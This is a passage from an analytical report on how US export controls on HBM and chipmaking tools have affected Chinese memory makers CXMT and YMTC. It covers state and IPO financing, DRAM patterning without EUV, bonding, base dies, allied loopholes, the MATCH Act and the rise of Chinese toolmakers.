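The third phase began operating on 31 December 2024, four weeks after the HBM rule. Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending* reported that its first 93 billion yuan would go to companies that make chipmaking materials and equipment. By August 2026 the disclosed deals fell into three groups, according to TrendForce, which relied on the Chinese trade publication ijiwei:

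- packaging and chip designs, including a stake in a Hefei company that packages several dies as one chip
- equipment and materials, the most active group
- AI chips and the switching chips that connect them

TrendForce lists no third-phase investment in CXMT or YMTC. The deal closest to HBM is a commitment of up to 450 million yuan, or 0.13% of the third phase's capital, to Piotech Jianke, which develops machines for bonding stacked dies. It was the first deal the third phase disclosed, in September 2025, nine months after the fund began operating.

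The fund may have made other, undisclosed investments, and it has years left to spend its money. But the deals known so far suggest that the controls changed what the fund buys. After Chinese chipmakers lost access to some foreign machines, the fund moved towards companies that might make replacements. If those companies succeed, CXMT could benefit too, though much later than it would from a direct investment in an HBM line.

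### The packaging plant in Shanghai

The largest sum publicly tied to Chinese HBM is 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.35 billion) for a packaging plant in Shanghai. *CXMT to invest US$2.35 billion in AI memory packaging fab* (Clarke) relays a Bloomberg report that CXMT's parent company planned the plant to assemble HBM from finished dies. In March 2024, the parent agreed to raise 10.8 billion yuan to help pay for the plant. It signed a land contract in June and aimed to start production in mid-2026.

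CXMT had raised large sums before, but as far as anyone has disclosed, that money was for ordinary DRAM. In December 2020 it raised 15.65 billion yuan from investors including the Big Fund's second phase and an investment fund of the phone maker Xiaomi. In February 2022 another 20 investors bought new shares at 2.22 yuan each, which works out to a total of about 18.6 billion yuan. The 39 billion yuan that Changxin Xinqiao raised in 2023 was also for a DRAM plant.

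A bigger DRAM plant gives CXMT's engineers practice that is useful for HBM. Otherwise, it helps HBM production only if CXMT uses some of the wafers to make it, which it had barely begun to do by the end of 2025.

### Who paid for the losses, and who pays now

CXMT depended heavily on outside financing (new shares and loans, less repayments) until 2025. Li Ziyan's figures show its cash flows in billions of yuan.

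| Period | Cash from operations | Net cash spent on investment | Net outside financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −2.0 | 26.9 | 39.0 |
| 2023 | −7.3 | 44.0 | 50.8 |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 72.4 | 77.2 |
| 2025 | 36.5 | 86.8 | 46.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 42.6 | 15.8 | 8.3 |

From 2022 to 2024, CXMT's operations used slightly more cash than they generated, so outsiders paid for almost everything it built. Outside funding nearly doubled in the two years after the October 2022 tool restrictions, which is some of the better evidence that controls attract money.

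CXMT had other reasons to raise more money. It was building new capacity, and the average price of its main products fell 44% in 2023 during an industry-wide DRAM slump. Li Ziyan credits Hefei with investing against the cycle, when private investors would have held back. In December 2024, the month of the HBM rule, a Hefei fund bought more CXMT shares at their original price because Country Garden, a Chinese property developer in a cash crisis, needed to sell them. The purchase was unrelated to the rule.

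CXMT's outside financing fell by 40% in 2025, the first full year of the HBM ban. The company needed less of it because its cash from operations had grown fivefold. In the first quarter of 2026, operations brought in more cash than in all of 2025 and nearly three times what CXMT spent on investment.

The global memory shortage explains most of this change. CXMT made a net profit of 33 billion yuan that quarter, after a loss of 2.83 billion a year earlier (Liu, 2026, *Can China’s memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving after IPO*). That profit would pay for the Shanghai packaging plant almost twice over. So by 2026 CXMT could finance HBM itself, and extra state money made much less difference than it would have in 2023.

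### The 2026 share listing

CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. It had planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan. At the final price of 8.66 yuan a share, the offer was worth 57.9 billion yuan, or 66.6 billion if the underwriters used their option to sell extra shares, according to the offering notice in China Securities Journal (2026). They did, and CXMT received 66.3 billion yuan after costs.

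The prospectus divides the original 29.5 billion yuan among three projects:

| Project | Billion yuan from the listing |
|---|---|
| Upgrading wafer production lines | 7.5 |
| Upgrading DRAM technology | 13.0 |
| Research on future DRAM | 9.0 |

None of these is an HBM project. Levi Li (2026), in *CXMT IPO leaves HBM off the funding list*, took this as a sign that CXMT was putting ordinary memory ahead of an aggressive push into HBM. That fits how CXMT has divided its wafers. However, the research project could easily include HBM, and CXMT may have had a reason not to mention it. The company was not on the Entity List in December 2024, and a prospectus describing HBM plans would have given Washington an argument for adding it. The lack of a named HBM project is therefore only moderate evidence that the IPO won't fund HBM.

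In September 2026 CXMT announced another 35 billion yuan of spending, according to Yicai's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities*. The company will spend 24.1 billion on a research base in Hefei and 10.8 billion on a plant that tests wafers and assembles memory modules. Of the total, 18 billion comes from the listing. CXMT did not disclose what the research base will work on. Construction should take 30 months, so the base can't add much to HBM output before 2029, even if it is devoted entirely to HBM.

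CXMT is also still seeking state money. In August 2026 it was discussing funding for a second Beijing plant with a development zone backed by the local government, according to China Money Network. The existing plant next to the site makes DRAM, and the outlet does not link the new plant to HBM.

Investors paid much more than CXMT had asked for. Some were state-backed, and others had business reasons for supporting the company. Its suppliers, cloud companies, device brands and carmakers all took part in the share placement reserved for strategic investors, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT IPO binds China's DRAM supply chain into one ecosystem* (2026). Fear of US controls could have influenced any of these investors, but CXMT had just earned 33 billion yuan in three months and would have attracted investors without that fear.

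Financial analysts treated the controls on tools mainly as a cost to CXMT. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported that the research firm Morningstar valued the shares at 14.90 yuan, less than a third of their first-day closing price. Morningstar cited CXMT's inability to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns. The bank Nomura was far more optimistic, but estimated that embargoes on equipment and materials could cut CXMT's profit in 2027 and 2028 by about a third. These valuations are weak evidence about the effect of the ban on HBM sales, because HBM was such a small part of CXMT's business.

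### The money against the dates of the controls

Much of the money came before the HBM rule. Amounts in this table are in billions of yuan, and the last column includes only sums publicly tied to HBM.

| Date | US controls | Chinese money | For HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | Big Fund, first phase: 138.7 | 0 |
| 2016 | | Hefei's first investment in CXMT: 14.4 | 0 |
| 2018 | Controls on ZTE (telecoms) and Fujian Jinhua (DRAM) | | |
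| 2019 | | Big Fund, second phase: 204.1 | 0 |
| December 2020 | | CXMT share sale: 15.65 | 0 |
| February 2022 | | CXMT share sale: about 18.6 | 0 |
| October 2022 | Limits on tools for advanced DRAM | | |
| 2023 | | Changxin Xinqiao: 39 | 0 |
| March to June 2024 | | Shanghai packaging plant: 17.1 | 17.1 |
| May 2024 | | Big Fund, third phase: 344 | 0.45 (September 2025) |
| December 2024 | Ban on HBM sales, wider limits on tools | | |
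| July 2026 | | CXMT listing: 66.3 | None named |
| September 2026 | | CXMT spending plan: 35, including 18 from the listing | None named |

The rows overlap, so they can't be summed. For example, Big Fund money appears again in the figures for the companies it invested in. Only 17.55 billion yuan in the table is publicly linked to HBM, and 97% of that is for a plant that CXMT's parent planned before the ban.

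One explanation is that China was carrying out a policy it already had. The State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for the chip industry in 2014, and the Big Fund followed the same year. In 2015, the *Made in China 2025* plan made chip self-sufficiency an industrial policy priority. CXMT and YMTC were both founded in 2016. The Big Fund's three phases began five years apart, which looks more like a schedule than a series of reactions to Washington.

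The AI boom also gave CXMT a commercial reason for its HBM projects of 2024, including its reported early work on HBM3E.

The other explanation is that Beijing and CXMT expected the controls. American commentators had already suggested them by the time CXMT began buying HBM equipment in February 2024. CXMT's parent raised money for the packaging plant a month later, and the Big Fund's third phase followed in May. A packaging plant that opened in 2026 made more commercial sense if Samsung might no longer be selling HBM to China by then.

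The dates fit both explanations, and CXMT could easily have acted for both reasons. The size of the Big Fund gives a rough idea of how much the controls might have added. The second phase was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan, roughly 44 billion less than its actual size. This benchmark is crude because it is based on only two points and doesn't account for inflation or industry growth. The second phase also came after the 2018 controls, which may have enlarged it too.

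Those earlier controls probably had the greatest effect on Chinese policy. Until 2018, chip self-sufficiency was an industrial goal. After the United States cut off ZTE that year and Huawei the next, it became one of Beijing's top national security priorities, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. CSIS puts government support for the effort at more than $100 billion and says Xi Jinping regularly gave it his personal attention. Some of that money would have come under the old policy, but a government usually spends more freely on security than on industrial development. Linghao Bao, an analyst at Trivium China, told Lim that the size of the third phase suggested Beijing had also become more confident of progress.

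If the United States had kept the earlier controls but never restricted HBM, China would probably have raised nearly all of the same money. If the United States had never restricted Chinese chip companies at all, the second and third phases of the Big Fund might have been considerably smaller, though nobody has shown by how much.

There are small signs of extra effort after December 2024. CXMT spent 6.3 billion yuan on research in 2024 and at least 9.6 billion in 2025, although its revenue grew much faster and stock awards to staff may account for part of the increase. In June 2026, CXMT, Alibaba and state investors set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund for long-term technology projects. Cao's *China chip giants form US$577 million ‘patient capital’ fund* presents the fund as a response to US curbs. This is one of the most direct links between the controls and new funding, but the fund is small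 and covers "hard tech" in general.

### Waste, corruption and the limits of money

A larger budget does not bring proportionate progress. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024, two months before the fund's third phase launched.

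Local governments have also backed chipmakers that failed. Lim describes Wuhan Hongxin, which had the backing of the Wuhan city government and hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers. Construction began in early 2018. Fraud and mismanagement left the company far short of money, and it closed in June 2021 without producing a chip for sale.

Hefei also lost money on a plasma-screen maker and a solar company before CXMT succeeded. Li Ziyan argues that the city learned from these failures to vet technologies and business partners more carefully. She doubts that many other cities could copy Hefei, because few have the budget to support one risky company for ten years or the experience to choose it well. This could weaken the acceleration argument, because if the controls prompt a rush of new investment, much of the extra money may come from places less capable than Hefei or go to weaker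 companies than CXMT.

Even good companies can use only so much money. Piotech Jianke, which makes bonding tools, had revenue of just 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37 million. The Big Fund can pay for more engineers and prototypes, but customers still have to test the machines before they trust them with expensive wafers. CXMT still had about 19 billion yuan of surplus money from its listing after its September plan, more than the cost of the Shanghai packaging plant.

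YMTC also had state money, with two phases of the Big Fund together owning more than 23% of the company. After the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2022, YMTC still had to shelve its most advanced flash memory, at least for a time, because its shareholders could not buy it the American tools it had lost access to.

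## Delays from restricted tools, and China's own toolmakers

CXMT cannot buy an EUV machine despite its record profits, which is the main reason defenders of the controls expect lasting delay. Chinese memory makers also lack experience, but that is easier to acquire. Engineers gain it by running wafers through a plant, which can take years but needs no export licence. A missing machine can stop a plant from advancing until someone in China builds a substitute or finds a way to do without it.

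Zakaria argued in late 2025 that etching and metal-gate transistors should not delay CXMT for long, and that bonding is a short-term problem. In this analysis, the lasting obstacles are patterning the most advanced DRAM and making the base die at the bottom of the stack, both because CXMT lacks EUV. Together they limit what CXMT can make well to roughly HBM4, and its successor, HBM4E, is probably out of reach.

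### Patterning DRAM without EUV

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use 193 nanometres. The best of these, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. In July 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to ship EUV equipment to SMIC, China's most advanced manufacturer of processors, according to Reuters reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China had gone without EUV for more than five years before the December 2024 rule. Repealing that rule alone would not let CXMT buy an EUV machine, so the longest delays in Zakaria's analysis come mostly from the earlier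 block on EUV sales.

CXMT can still make finer patterns than its DUV machines print directly. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the machine prints a set of lines, and the plant coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines, leaving twice as many lines of film. Repeating the process doubles the number again. This works best for long parallel lines. It is harder to make the small contacts that join each memory cell's transistor to its wiring and to the capacitor that holds the charge, and these contacts eventually require EUV.

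Micron put off adopting EUV for as long as it could, so its history shows how far a DRAM maker can advance with DUV alone. The table uses Micron's names for the DRAM generations. Samsung and SK Hynix call the last three 1a, 1b and 1c. Wang and colleagues estimated the CXMT equivalents.

| DRAM generation | HBM it can serve | Micron's lithography | CXMT's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1z | Up to HBM3 | DUV | Fourth generation, most of its 2026 output |
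| 1α | HBM3E | DUV | Fifth generation |
| 1β | HBM3E and HBM4 | DUV | None yet |
| 1γ | HBM4E | EUV for one layer | None yet |

Zakaria expects that CXMT can follow Micron as far as 1β. At 1γ, production without EUV would be either impossible or very wasteful. Wasteful seems more likely, since Micron needed EUV for only one layer of that generation. By some estimates, EUV cuts the number of process steps by 20% to 30% and raises yield by 3% to 5%. A government that wanted the memory badly enough might pay for the longer process.

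### Etching and metal gates

The through-silicon vias that connect the layers of an HBM stack start as deep, narrow holes, which in current HBM are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep. The part of the December 2024 rule aimed most directly at HBM restricts foreign machines for making these holes, but Chinese machines already seem good enough to replace the foreign ones. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, advertises a machine that can make holes as narrow as 1 micrometre and several hundred micrometres deep. Its rival Naura probably has a comparable one. Advertised specifications can overstate a machine's performance, however, and the Chinese machines may work more slowly than foreign ones.

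The holes for DRAM capacitors are more demanding. They were about 40 times as deep as they were wide when the industry first went below 20 nanometres, and estimates for the most advanced generations are closer to 60. Chinese toolmakers sell machines for this step too. Zakaria concludes that neither etching nor deposition, which lays down thin films, will hold China back much. The supporting figures make that less certain, because China meets only about 15% of its own need for advanced etching tools and 5% to 10% of its need for deposition tools. Chinese plants that buy most of these machines abroad do not yet know whether domestic ones can replace them in full-volume production.

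A DRAM die also has transistors around the edge of the memory array that control the cells. Engineers long made these transistors faster by thinning the insulation under their gates, until current began to leak through. A high-κ metal gate addresses the leakage by replacing the traditional gate materials. It helped SK Hynix raise speed by 33% and cut power use by 21%. Processor makers have used metal gates for years, but memory cells on the same wafer can't tolerate as much heat, so a DRAM maker has to develop its own version.

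CXMT was reportedly struggling with metal gates in late 2025. Zakaria thought it would overcome the problem because it needed practice more than equipment. That judgement has held up well so far, as CXMT announced in September 2026 that it was mass-producing DRAM with its own metal-gate process (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*).

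### Bonding the stack

After making the dies, a manufacturer has to join eight or more of them without cracking or bending any. Samsung and Micron use heat and pressure to bond the dies one at a time, with a film as glue. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with an epoxy compound. Its method is faster and lets more heat escape, which matters because HBM failures are the leading cause of AI chip failures.

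US controls do not restrict the bonding machines for either method. CXMT has reportedly chosen SK Hynix's method, though Wang and colleagues consider this unsettled. If CXMT does use it, the company will have to learn to keep very thin dies flat and find a suitable epoxy. SK Hynix spent years developing its epoxy with the Japanese company Namics and has exclusive rights to it. Some Chinese sources name a domestic company, Huahai Chengke, as CXMT's supplier, but nobody has confirmed this.

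CXMT would face these problems even without US restrictions. Bonding accounts for part of its low HBM yields, so the controls don't explain all of its current delay. Wang and colleagues report that even the leading manufacturers have trouble with cracked dies and heat in 12-layer HBM4.

### The base die and the limit around HBM4

The base die passes data between the processor and the memory dies above it, so it sets the maximum bandwidth of the stack. Manufacturers used to make it with their own DRAM processes. With HBM4, they began moving to the more advanced processes used for processors, and paying TSMC to make the dies. The best base dies use a 5-nanometre process or below. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it cannot get much beyond 7 nanometres without very poor yields.

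CXMT has several ways to make HBM4 anyway. Once it has a 1β DRAM process, it could use that for the base die, as Micron does. Micron's HBM4 runs each of the stack's 2,048 data connections at about 9 gigabits a second, for a total of 2.3 terabytes a second. SK Hynix and Samsung reach at least 10 gigabits per connection, or about 2.6 terabytes in total. CXMT could also use a 12-nanometre base die, which manufacturers already offer for cheaper HBM4. TSMC could probably make advanced base dies for CXMT without breaking US rules, but experts told Zakaria that it might refuse for political reasons.

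Even inferior HBM4 would be a great improvement for Chinese chip designers. The industry standard requires at least 8 gigabits a second per connection, or 2 terabytes a second per stack, about two and a half times what a standard HBM3 stack delivers. The lack of restricted tools becomes a severe limit at HBM4E, where Micron too has turned to TSMC for the base die and the memory dies above it need 1γ DRAM. Until CXMT reaches that generation, it can make HBM without those tools, but its HBM will arrive later, cost more and run somewhat slower.

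### Why the tool ban takes effect late

Ray Wang estimated in ChinaTalk in spring 2025 that CXMT's stockpiled tools would last through 2026 or 2027. Other Chinese chipmakers stockpiled tools too. CSIS found that the three biggest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, even as the controls became stricter. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had. CSIS concluded that many machines had not yet been installed.

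A production line that starts up in 2026 may therefore consist largely of machines bought in 2023 or 2024. CXMT's current output is weak evidence of how well it could expand without foreign suppliers. If Wang's estimate is right, it is only now starting to have to do so.

Service is harder to stockpile. Chipmaking machines need spare parts and regular adjustment, and toolmakers' engineers help customers get more out of them. As the restrictions tightened, American toolmakers told their maintenance staff at CXMT to leave. Wang expected this to hurt CXMT's DRAM and HBM. The first signs would be lower yields and more unplanned stoppages, but CXMT does not publish data on either.

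Wang and colleagues do not expect a sudden halt when the stockpile runs out. They forecast that CXMT's total capacity will rise from about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026 and 500,000 by the end of 2028. To reach those levels, CXMT must have bought more tools in 2025 than Wang thought, or still be able to buy what it needs from foreign and Chinese suppliers. In either case, the tool ban would limit the quality of CXMT's memory more than the number of wafers it processes.

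### Gaps that remain open

The December 2024 rule applies to any chipmaking machine containing a chip made with American technology, which describes nearly every machine built outside China, but it exempts companies from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls of their own. Those countries' controls are looser in some respects. Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older immersion DUV machines, according to AI Frontiers, and Chinese plants use them for multiple patterning.

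The exemptions also help CXMT buy other tools. AI Frontiers attributes CXMT's absence from the Entity List to Japan's lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. US officials considered adding CXMT in 2025 but seem to have shelved the idea during trade talks. The controls also left out machines for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder and so makes the stack thinner. Manufacturers will probably need hybrid bonding for later generations of HBM.

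Congress may close some of these gaps with the MATCH Act. The bill's March draft would have Washington press allied countries to match its controls (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026). According to the office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, it would also stop sales and servicing at listed Chinese plants, including all of CXMT's. Allies would have 150 days to comply before Washington extended its own rules to their companies (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). An amendment dropped a proposed country-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which make deep holes at very low temperatures.

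The bill would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China. ASML currently needs a licence only for the more advanced ones, according to van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

By late November the MATCH Act was part of the Senate's defence bill, but it had not become law. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" shortly before a summit on 2 December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). So in early December 2026 Chinese plants could still buy older immersion machines, and allied companies could still sell and service tools that American ones could not. The gap for bonding machines probably remains too.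 ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists lithography, etching, deposition and testing tools, but no bonding machines.

If the bill passes, the 150 days would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile, as they did with HBM in December 2024. The ban on servicing could have a larger effect than the ban on sales, because it would reach machines that China already has. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) puts the number of advanced lithography machines at stake at about 350. Without ASML's support, they might gradually wear out. But Chinese engineers would also have good reason to take them apart and learn to make the parts, without ASML there to see it.

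### CXMT's fifth-generation DRAM

On 20 September 2026, CXMT announced that its fifth-generation DRAM platform had entered mass production. The platform's first products were two 24-gigabit memory chips for phones and other portable devices, each with 50% more capacity than its predecessor. CXMT's marketing chief, Luo Xiaodong, said the company's process was now on par with the most advanced in mass production (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *China's CXMT says new memory-chip platform enters mass production*, Reuters).

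The announcement came sooner than some analysts had expected. In early 2025, according to DIGITIMES, the chip research firm TechInsights expected CXMT to finish developing the process by late 2025 and make samples in the second half of 2026. CXMT says it reached mass production at about the time TechInsights expected samples. That would put it perhaps several months ahead of that forecast, depending on how many chips CXMT counts as mass production.

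CXMT's most striking figure was a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres for the active area, the strips of silicon that contain the memory cells' transistors. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern. CXMT made these lines with quadruple patterning, which divides the half-pitch printed by the machine by four. An immersion DUV machine can print a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres in one exposure, so the practical limit with quadruple patterning is around 10. To reach 11.95, CXMT needs to start with a half-pitch of 47.8 nanometres, well within the machine's range. It could therefore plausibly have achieved this figure without EUV or any secret machine.

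A half-pitch this small shows that CXMT can control film thickness and etching very precisely. But half-pitch measures regular parallel lines, which suit quadruple patterning best. It does not show how well CXMT makes the contacts for which other manufacturers eventually need EUV, or what yield, cost or speed CXMT achieves.

It is also unclear how far CXMT is behind. The Chinese technology site 快科技, commenting on CXMT's announcement, put the platform at the level of 1c, the generation that Samsung and SK Hynix were then ramping up. 快科技 based this on comparing the half-pitch with the approximate sizes associated with DRAM generations, which is risky because manufacturers no longer define generations by one common measurement. In June, before CXMT published its figures, Wang and colleagues had rated the platform as equivalent to 1a, two generations before 1c. Independent analysts could settle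 the matter by cutting open one of the new chips and measuring the whole cell.

CXMT says the platform produces at least 50% more dies per wafer than the previous one. Pan and Baptista point out that this counts all dies before testing. If 85% of dies worked on the old platform and only about 57% worked on the new one, a 50% increase in total dies would leave CXMT with about the same number of working dies per wafer.

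Despite these uncertainties, the platform is evidence against the stronger claims for the tool ban's effectiveness. The United States restricted tools for advanced DRAM plants in October 2022, and four years later CXMT is still moving to new generations. This is consistent with Zakaria's analysis, which allowed for this generation and the next. That analysis would be in doubt if CXMT reached 1γ at a reasonable yield without EUV. Making HBM's larger dies on the new platform is a separate challenge.

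CXMT may also be able to make denser memory without printing finer lines. TechNode's *CXMT plans next-generation DDR5 server memory using denser DRAM architecture* (2026) reported that CXMT planned to launch server memory with a "4F²" cell by the end of 2026. F is the width of the smallest feature, and today's standard cell has an area of 6F². The new cell would therefore be a third smaller, which would otherwise require lines about 18% finer. Such designs usually stand the transistor upright, which makes lithography easier but etching and deposition harder. This would suit CXMT because Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in etching and deposition than in lithography. But CXMT has so far announced only a plan, and a denser cell in server memory would not solve the HBM base die problem.

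### Have the controls created rival toolmakers?

Critics of the tool ban expect it to help Chinese toolmakers improve until the ban is no longer effective. A chipmaker that might lose its American suppliers has good reason to help a Chinese supplier improve its machines, even if they are worse at first. CXMT said it worked with Chinese equipment makers on critical steps of its new platform. The lack of EUV also brings these toolmakers more business, because chipmakers without it need extra rounds of patterning, and each round requires more etching and deposition.

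According to press reports, Chinese toolmakers had 25% of China's equipment market in 2024 and 35% in 2025, with about 40% in etching and film deposition. In his CSIS study, Gregory Allen found a share of only 9.6% in 2023, though the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%. A rise from 9.6% to 35% in two years would be extraordinary, so the estimates probably don't all measure the same thing. The share has very likely grown quickly, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

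In 2023 Chinese toolmakers sold almost exclusively to plants making older kinds of chips, according to Allen. China has been building many such plants, so its toolmakers could gain a large share of the market without selling much for advanced DRAM. A high average share also doesn't make a plant independent, because the plant needs a machine for every step. A plant with Chinese tools for everything except lithography still cannot make a chip without a foreign machine. Ricketts's office lists immersion lithography among the tools China cannot make.

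Foreign companies still have roughly two-thirds of the market, if the press figures are right. Allen argues that the controls mostly changed what these companies sell, because China buys fewer advanced machines than it otherwise would and more machines for older chips. Some of the machines for older chips also work for advanced ones, and Chinese plants probably use them to support advanced production.

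Allen argues that the controls did not cause the boom in Chinese toolmaking. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap set targets for replacing foreign equipment, including Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the broad controls of October 2022. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after the controls, though its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment, which the United States had not restricted.

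Allen offers two explanations for the slower growth. The first is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 frightened Beijing and Chinese chipmakers into supporting local toolmakers, but still let those toolmakers buy American parts and hire American experts. YMTC, for example, began replacing American tools in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. By 2022 Chinese enthusiasm for local tools was already close to its maximum, and the new controls mainly cut off the foreign help. The second is that Chinese plants bought so many foreign machines in advance that they temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. Allen grants that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

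If the first explanation is correct, the threat of controls did more to speed up Chinese toolmaking than the controls themselves. Critics of the controls would then have to accept that the later, stricter ones may have slowed the toolmakers down, and defenders that years of warnings and partial measures gave China both a motive to replace foreign tools and time to learn from them.

Allen concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its effort, so Washington should make that effort as expensive and complicated as possible. He compares chip tools to nuclear submarines: if the United States offered to sell them, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. The comparison fits the Chinese government. Chinese chip plants, however, are businesses that for decades bought foreign machines because those were better, so the controls probably changed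 the plants' behaviour more than the government's.

Allen also warns that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. The current tool ban looks a lot like a half measure because it exempts allies and older machines, so his study supports a stricter ban more than it supports the current one. Its data end in 2024, so it can't show how the December 2024 rule has worked.

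Faster progress in toolmaking does not necessarily bring faster progress in HBM. CXMT's yields suffer while it helps a Chinese supplier fix an unreliable etching machine, a problem it could have avoided by buying a proven machine from Lam Research, an American toolmaker. The benefit comes later, when the Chinese machine works and Washington cannot cut off the supply. The tool ban could easily delay Chinese HBM in the 2020s and make its production more secure in the 2030s.

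### A Chinese EUV machine

The same trade-off applies to EUV, on a larger scale. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government wanted it to produce them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

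Besides producing the light, the machine needs extremely precise mirrors and has to run reliably enough for a factory to depend on it. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but commercial chips made with the technology did not appear until 2019. A team with firsthand knowledge of a working design should need less time. But even if the prototype makes a chip in 2028, CXMT would probably not have EUV machines in volume production until some years later.

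The ban on EUV sales has almost certainly made China's need for its own machine more urgent, but the dates Reuters reported are no earlier than the 2015 roadmap's target of producing EUV machines in China before 2030. Without the ban, Chinese plants could have been using ASML's machines since about 2019. For Chinese memory makers, the ban has meant a decade or so without EUV in exchange for a domestic machine that might not have existed otherwise.

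### Doing without HBM

China could also reduce its need for HBM. The leading chipmakers adopted HBM because it was the easiest way to supply data fast enough, Zakaria notes, but for a country that has trouble making it, something else may be easier. Candidates include:

- high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory instead of DRAM and so holds much more data, but responds more slowly
- computing in memory, which does some of the arithmetic where the data are stored, so that less data has to move
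- magnetic and ferroelectric memory, which store data by different physical effects from DRAM
- software such as a unified cache manager, which keeps the most urgently needed data in HBM and moves the rest to cheaper memory

Zakaria considers all of these far from widespread adoption. The new kinds of memory would also need their own factories and years of work to improve yields. Software is the easiest to introduce, but it only makes scarce HBM go further.

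Huawei probably already uses large quantities of ordinary DRAM in place of HBM in its Ascend 950PR. This lets China make more AI chips with the memory that CXMT can produce now. It also reduces the pressure to perfect HBM, so a workaround prompted by the product ban could give China more computing power while delaying its own advanced HBM.

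## China's earlier catch-up in NAND and DRAM

China has built two large memory makers since 2016, and both were about six years old when the United States restricted their access to chipmaking tools. YMTC, which makes NAND flash, lost most of its access to American suppliers in 2022, while CXMT, which makes DRAM, kept much of its access. If cutting off a Chinese firm speeds up its progress, YMTC should have gained on its foreign rivals faster than CXMT did after 2022.

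The NAND and DRAM histories provide evidence only about the effects of the tool ban. The US never stopped Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron from selling flash and ordinary DRAM in China, so YMTC and CXMT had to win customers who could still buy foreign memory.

### How YMTC reached the frontier

NAND makers used to raise capacity by shrinking memory cells on a flat surface. Below about 20 nanometres, the cells leaked charge and interfered with neighbouring cells, so the industry began to stack them vertically. Samsung mass-produced the first stacked chip, which had 24 layers, in 2013, according to 腾讯科技's *中国存储穿越被围堵的10年*. When YMTC started in Wuhan in 2016, its rivals had decades of patents but only a short lead in stacking.

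Every NAND chip has an array of memory cells and circuits that control them. Manufacturers had put the circuits beside the array, which takes up space, or underneath it, which makes the two harder to manufacture together. YMTC makes the two parts on separate wafers and bonds them together, a method it calls Xtacking. Each wafer goes through the process that suits it, and the plant can work on both at once. YMTC says this makes the chip about 25% smaller, according to 雅萱 (2026), in *日赚3.7亿、募资330亿碾压长鑫！长江存储IPO招股书里的“冰与火”*. The method was risky because nobody had used it to make 3D NAND in volume, and misaligned or badly joined wafers would ruin the yield.

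YMTC reached the technical frontier in NAND within five years of making China's first 3D NAND chip in October 2017. It was mass-producing 64-layer chips by 2019, then moved to 128 layers and, in 2022, to 232. Samsung then had only samples of a 236-layer chip, and SK Hynix was not yet mass-producing its 238-layer one, according to 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *2022 NAND Process Technology Comparison* rated YMTC's chip the densest of its type on the market and comparable in performance to Micron's.

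YMTC did this with foreign tools, before any significant US controls applied to it. Its method has lasted. Kioxia, a Japanese rival, later adopted a design similar to YMTC's, and Samsung signed a patent agreement with YMTC in 2025 that covers wafer bonding.

### The cut-off in late 2022

In early 2022 YMTC passed Apple's tests and was about to become the third supplier of flash for the iPhone, 虎嗅网 reports. On 7 October Washington restricted tools for making NAND with 128 or more layers. It also put YMTC on the Unverified List, which covers firms whose use of American goods US officials could not check. It added YMTC to the Entity List on 15 December, according to TrendForce's *YMTC Officially Included in Entity List on 12/15* (2022).

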